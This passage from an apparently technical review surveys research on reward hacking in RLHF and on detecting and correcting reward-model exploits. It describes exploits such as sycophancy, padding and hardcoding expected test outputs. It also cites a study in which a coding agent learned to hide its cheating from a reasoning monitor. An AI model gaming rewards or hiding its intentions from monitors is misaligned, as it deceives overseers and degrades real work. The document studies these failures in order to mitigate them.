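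The guarantee allows this loss because it applies only to comparisons with policies that the data cover, which excludes a policy that often gives the excellent answer. Training could even make a model that already favoured the best answer stop favouring it. Rashidinejad and Tian study a case in which the initial model favours the best of three choices but the dataset rarely includes it. If the best choice is one point better than another, it still loses a single comparison 27% of the time. They prove that in this case DPO, with or without a supervised loss, has at least about a 10% chance of producing a policy whose reward is more than 0.1 below the best, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their pessimistic method, POWER, also fails here, although it succeeds in the opposite case, where a poor choice wins a rare comparison by luck.

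Their remedy falls back on the initial model where the data are thin, instead of assuming the worst. During training, they gradually move the labels of rarely compared pairs towards the model's current preferences, which shrinks the updates from those pairs before the model changes much. Adding these dynamic labels to POWER raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points in four settings. This protects good behaviour the initial model already has, but cannot show whether a new kind of response is good.

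### When every reward model shares an error

The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is in the class. If every reward model that fits the data scores the same exploit too high, so does the most pessimistic one. Suppose every reward model in the class scores answers in proportion to how warm they sound. In 10,000 comparisons, people prefer answers with warmth 1 to answers with warmth 0, which fixes the weight on warmth at about 1. A flattering answer with warmth 5 then scores about 5 under every reward model that fits, although people would dislike it.

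AdvPO's uncertainty estimate would not reveal the problem. In this example the estimate is $5b/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or at most 0.2 points for the values of $b$ that Zhang and colleagues tried. The representation does not distinguish flattery from ordinary warmth, so the formula counts flattery as more of a familiar quality.

Ensembles have the same limitation. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several ways of combining reward models are special cases or approximations of one pessimistic score,

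$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over the scores that the members give a response. A large $\beta$ gives roughly the mean and a small one roughly the minimum. If eight of ten members score an exploit at 5 and two score it at 0, the mean is 4, but with $\beta=1$ the pessimistic score is about 1.6. If all ten score it at 5, the pessimistic score is 5 for every $\beta$. Hahami and colleagues conclude that pessimism is only as informative as the estimate of uncertainty behind it.

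Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward model ensembles reduced overoptimization, and that they worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. But some forms of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar mistakes.

Relocation can also occur when all the reward models that fit the data share an error. In the three-answer example, suppose the comparisons correct padding but every reward model that fits them still scores flattery at 5. The probability of the flattering answer then grows, just as it did when developers corrected only the padded answer. Pessimism removes the exploits that the reward models score differently, and part of the probability of those exploits moves to the one that every model scores too high. To correct that exploit, developers need a different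 class of reward models or new labels on responses that show the error. They can use a separate policy to look for such responses.

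## Evidence on whether exploits disappear or move

A second policy trained only to fool the reward model can find exploits before the main policy does. Developers can then retrain the reward model on the exploiting responses or penalize them directly. Several groups have tried this since 2025. They found fairly clear evidence that the exploits they looked for became rarer, but few checked whether other exploits became more common.

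### Searching with a second policy

Adv-RM, the method introduced in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), rewards a search policy for responses that the target reward model scores above the starting model's average but that a second reward model scores very low. Only extreme disagreement between the two reward models suggests that a response is unlike the training data and probably bad. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70 among the search policy's outputs but only −0.05 among the starting model's own outputs.

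With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the search found, for every one of 128 test prompts, a response that the target scored above average and the gold model scored far below average. A policy overoptimized in the ordinary way produced such responses for about 1% of prompts. Bukharin and colleagues also ran the search on three leading public reward models, and human annotators judged the target's ranking wrong in 79–100% of the pairs. One of these models gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

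To correct these errors, they paired each bad response with an above-average response from the starting model and automatically labelled the above-average one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, retrained the reward model from scratch and searched again. They stopped after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeded. Adding more pairs per round made the final policy worse, perhaps because the search policy's responses were too similar to one another.

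Policies trained on the corrected reward model reached a slightly higher peak gold reward and lost much less of it afterwards. In a second experiment, with human preference data and language-model judges, the policy kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The whole procedure took three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

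The correction reduced overoptimization, but it is unclear why. Bukharin and colleagues found that ordinary overoptimized policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting, which are very different from gibberish or missing punctuation. Training on the new pairs may have made the reward model give lower scores to unfamiliar responses in general, much as pessimistic training does. The researchers tracked only one exploit in the trained policies, length, which grew little, so the experiment can't show whether other exploits became more common.

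### What a failed search shows

A failed search means that this search policy could not find a response on which these two reward models strongly disagree. Exploits that both models overrate can remain, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The search policy is steered away from such exploits because its reward subtracts the second model's score, with about ten times the weight given to the target's. A response that both models place three standard deviations above average receives a reward of 3 − 30 = −27. A response that the target places one standard deviation above average and the second model places one below receives 1 + 10 = 11.

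The two reward models in the gold-model experiments learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably shared many errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) provides a way to estimate how much a search based on disagreement would miss. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models, which take two responses and predict the winner directly, on separate parts of UltraFeedback. A language model supplied the "true" preferences.

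The five models' average prediction was right 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59.4% on the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign. But the overall error rate was 24.3%, so the tenth with the most disagreement contained only about 17% of the errors.

Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies to search for errors. One writes a response that is hard to disagree about, and the other reads it and writes an alternative that makes the five preference models disagree as much as possible. On new prompts, 9.6% of the trained policies' comparisons were confirmed errors with high disagreement, compared with 4.4% for the untrained policies. The trained policies' comparisons contained fewer errors overall (19.4% against 34.3%), since they produced more high-disagreement errors but far fewer of the others. Formenti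 and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on these errors, and they leave open whether doing so would make the models more robust.

Whether a search finds an exploit also depends on how long and how widely the policy searches. If a search fails on all 128 test prompts, it could still succeed on up to about 2.3% of prompts in general, at 95% confidence. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a response that the policy never produces, so it can miss rare exploits. The flattering answer in the three-answer example makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs, so a search that started from that policy and drew 5,000 outputs would have a 61% chance of never producing it.

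Training an ordinary policy for a long time is a better test, because nothing in its training steers it away from errors that the two reward models share. On human preference data, the corrected reward model delayed the loss of quality by a factor of two to three but did not prevent it, which suggests that some exploits survived both rounds.

### A detector that reads the reward model's representations

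In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector to flag responses that exploit the reward model. They leave the reward model frozen, so its scores don't change as they would with retraining. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small network that takes the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability that the response's quality is genuine. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a policy that learns to earn high scores without being flagged.

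After this contest, Beigi and colleagues froze the Auditor and trained an ordinary policy. They multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate, so suspicious responses lost most of their reward. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%.

As a control, they retrained the reward model on the Hacker's outputs without an Auditor. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy. Code gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hardcoding the expected outputs.

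| | Starting model | Ordinary PPO | Adv-RM | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Held-out coding tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

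The Auditor reduced all three exploits the most, with almost no loss of helpfulness, but code gaming remained nearly five times as common as in the starting model.

Retraining removed about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and length but slightly less than half of the increase in code gaming, and it lowered helpfulness by almost nine points. Beigi and colleagues say some exploits remained because a policy can eventually circumvent a retrained reward model, but they do not measure this. The retraining targeted the same sycophancy and code gaming that remained, so a simpler explanation is that the correction was incomplete. An exploit that fell and later rose again, or a new one that took its place, would be evidence for their explanation.

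The size of the benefit is uncertain for two other reasons. First, Beigi and colleagues don't report the trained policies' KL divergence from the starting model, and the Auditor also shrinks genuine rewards, which by itself would keep a policy closer to that model. Second, their account of code gaming is inconsistent. They describe true performance under ordinary PPO as collapsing below the starting model's, but in their main results the PPO policy passes more held-out tests than the starting model.

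### Exploits that grow and shrink together

Beigi and colleagues found that exploits can grow together, whereas relocation suggests that they compete, with one gaining the probability that another loses. The Hacker's sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7% when they trained it only on code gaming, and its code gaming rose from 4.2% to 28.3% when they trained it only on sycophancy.

The closed-form solution can't explain this. It treats each prompt separately, so training on coding prompts would leave the optimal answers to other prompts unchanged. The spread must come from the network weights that all prompts share. A policy seems to learn something general about earning reward without doing the task, and it may then apply a habit learned from one exploit to another that developers have not yet corrected.

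Corrections spread too. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 tokens to 178, and one trained only on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. This is the opposite of relocation, since correcting one exploit made another rarer. It may work because sycophantic and padded answers look similar inside the reward model. Auditors trained on either one could recognize the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75–0.77. (AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, and 0.5 is guessing.)

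Transfer to or from code gaming was weaker, at 0.55–0.62, but the Auditor trained on sycophancy still lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. A detector that performs little better than chance probably did not catch many exploits, so part of this reduction may come from weaker rewards overall.

These experiments cover three exploits that researchers already knew about. The policy trained with the Auditor may have developed others that nobody counted, particularly because the Auditor was frozen while the policy trained against it.

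### Writing new penalties during training

Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keeps searching for exploits while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward-model scores, looks for undesirable patterns among the higher-scoring ones, and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applies. Dynalize removes a penalty once no response in a sample triggers it.

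The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model does not score the policy's reasoning, but the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the story prompts came from also rose, from 1% to 59%.

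Outside benchmarks, in which another language model grades the responses, served as the measure of quality.

| Benchmark | Training | Best score | Final score | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval, counselling (1–6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| MindEval, counselling (1–6) | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing (0–100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
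| EQ-Bench, creative writing (0–100) | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize had lower reward-model scores but better responses than the ordinary runs. Even the best checkpoints of the ordinary runs did not match it, so the penalties did more than slow the policy down. The same model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, but two other judges found similar or larger gains in counselling. Quality still declined a little after its peak in both Dynalize runs, and the paper does not compare the policies at equal KL.

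Replies also showed fewer bad habits under Dynalize. The model wrote 20 penalties for counselling. More than 90% of replies from the ordinary run triggered at least one, and those replies triggered more than four on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

The penalties give some hints that exploits moved. New ones kept appearing until step 187, and five of the 20 are differently worded penalties for explaining the science behind a suggestion when the patient did not ask. The policy may have moved to a form of the habit that the earlier wording did not cover, or the model writing the penalties may simply have produced overlapping ones. In the story task, a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25, dropped out and returned at step 45. An exploit can come back if the correction for it lapses once the exploit becomes rare, or if a reward model is retrained only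 on the newest data.

### Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits

The Dynalize researchers also used their penalties to correct the counselling reward model. They collected about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the rejected one triggered at least one, then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so comparisons. When a policy was trained on the new model's scores alone, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while its reward-model score kept climbing. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did not reveal this problem.

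The policy again did better with Dynalize added than with the retrained reward model alone. The gain persisted because Dynalize searches the new policy's outputs again and penalizes the exploits it finds there, rather than relying on the list that developers used for retraining.

This second search produced 15 penalties. The researchers call them mostly different from the original 20, but at least six closely match earlier ones, including stacked questions, restating what the patient just said, and offering a menu of options. Retraining had therefore not fully removed the old exploits. One of the new exploits was replying with a word or two, such as "Night.", nearly the reverse of the padding that many of the original penalties targeted. Since the rejected replies in the new pairs were often padded, the reward model may have learned to prefer shorter replies without limit.

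How the researchers chose the preferred replies could also have encouraged exploits to move. Each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. If that model overrated a habit missing from the list, such as praising the patient's insight, the preferred replies would tend to have more of it than the rejected ones. Retraining would then raise the habit's score further. Praise of this kind appeared among the new penalties, but the paper reports no test of this explanation. The same kind of risk arises in Adv-RM when the target's own scores are used to choose the preferred responses.

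This is the most direct evidence among these studies that exploits move, but it is incomplete. The paper does not report how common each habit was in the second run, so a "new" habit may have been just as common under the original reward model without being noticed. The researchers had also corrected the filter for accepting penalties, so some of the difference between the lists may come from the search.

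### Can the two models settle on shared blind spots?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. If so, training the two together could leave a stable error that neither model's training would correct. The survey cites two studies for the claim, but neither seems to demonstrate it.

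Wolf and colleagues ran an experiment with repeated retraining. Some overoptimization remained after the last round, but they did not count individual exploits, so it could have come from a different error each round.

The other is a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues of a monitor that reads a coding agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. According to the survey, once the monitor's verdict became part of the training signal, the agent learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. This shows a policy moving its exploitation to where the monitor can't detect it. But in the survey's account only the policy adapts, so the experiment does not show two models converging on a shared error.

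Later in the survey, Wang and colleagues make a narrower version of this claim, which has more support. They warn that the two models can collapse into shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop provides information about quality, and they cite a system whose self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. Such a collapse is also possible under the theory of stable reward models, as the example of a policy that always flatters showed. Fresh labels on varied outputs make it less likely, and the cited work does not show that it happens often when developers collect such labels.

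The survey recommends adversarial training because it keeps correcting the evaluator's blind spots. It gives *Adversarial Preference Optimization* as an example, but that method's experiments did not measure whether the corrections lasted through long training.

### Sorting the evidence

| Study and correction | Effect on quality | Effect on exploits | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues: reward model retrained on search results | Slightly higher peak, later decline | Length grew little, others not counted | Reduction, relocation unknown |
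| Beigi and colleagues: reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | Mixed | Three known exploits fell but remained common | Partial reduction, relocation unknown |
| Beigi and colleagues: Auditor | Better on most measures | Three known exploits fell, even with an Auditor trained on another exploit | Reduction, no relocation among the three |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*: penalties during training | Higher peak, smaller decline | Fewer listed habits per reply, with some variants and one return | Reduction, with possible relocation |
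| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*: retrained reward model | Still rises and then falls | Some old habits remained and new ones appeared | Probable relocation, rates not reported |
| Formenti and colleagues: search without correction | Not tested | Not tested | Cannot tell |

Earlier experiments by Wiliński and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues fit the same pattern. Both groups found that quality improved after retraining, but neither studied any exploit other than length in detail.

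There is better evidence that exploits decrease than that they move, partly because a decrease is easier to detect. Researchers can show a decrease with one measure of quality, but they can detect a move only if they count an exploit that they did not correct. None of these studies includes a reward model that accounts for how the policy will respond to it, so they provide little evidence about the bilevel formulation.

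### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would train the same language model with four kinds of reward model: one that stays fixed, one retrained in alternation with the policy, one that anticipates the policy's response, and one trained adversarially against golden answers. It would give each reward model the same label budget, compare the policies at equal KL, and track every known exploit in all four policies.

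Wolf and colleagues' setup, with four rounds of 1,000 comparisons, is small enough to build on and would give each method a limit of 4,000 comparisons. The method with a fixed reward model would use all 4,000 on the starting model's outputs. The alternating and anticipating methods would use 1,000 per round on their latest policies' outputs and differ only in the response term. Golden answers take more work than comparisons, so each should count as more than one comparison. If writing one takes as long as judging ten pairs, 200 golden answers would use half the limit. An extra run with the same golden answers and a reward model frozen after the first round would separate the benefit of updating the reward model from the benefit of the data.

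Researchers should use the same policy-training algorithm in every run, repeat runs with several random seeds, and plot gold reward over the whole range of KL. Because the gold model supplies labels, they would also need evaluations from people or a separate judge that plays no part in training.

Researchers could plant some exploits to make the count of exploits as complete as possible. All runs would start from the same initial dataset, with some labels flipped so that the reward model overrates chosen features, such as a closing summary or a particular phrase. These features should range from common to very rare in the reference policy's outputs, because searches and fresh labels both tend to miss rare exploits.

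For exploits that nobody planted, the researchers could run the same automated search on every policy, combine the results into one list and count each item in every run's saved outputs. Dynalize's comparison used a list from only one of its two runs, which may leave out habits that developed only in the other. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of outputs, they would need about 3,000 outputs. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2% requires about 2,300 outputs from each policy.

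To measure relocation directly, the researchers would need to correct one planted exploit at a time and compare the result with a matching run that continues without the correction. Any extra growth in the other exploits would be due to the correction. They should also compare the probability of each remaining exploit with that of good answers to the same prompts. If the ratio stays constant, the exploit has only taken its proportional share of the freed probability, as the closed-form solution predicts. If the ratio shifts towards the exploit, either retraining the reward model has raised the exploit's relative score or the policy's training has favoured it for some other reason. Scoring the same saved responses with the old and new reward models would show whether its relative score has risen.
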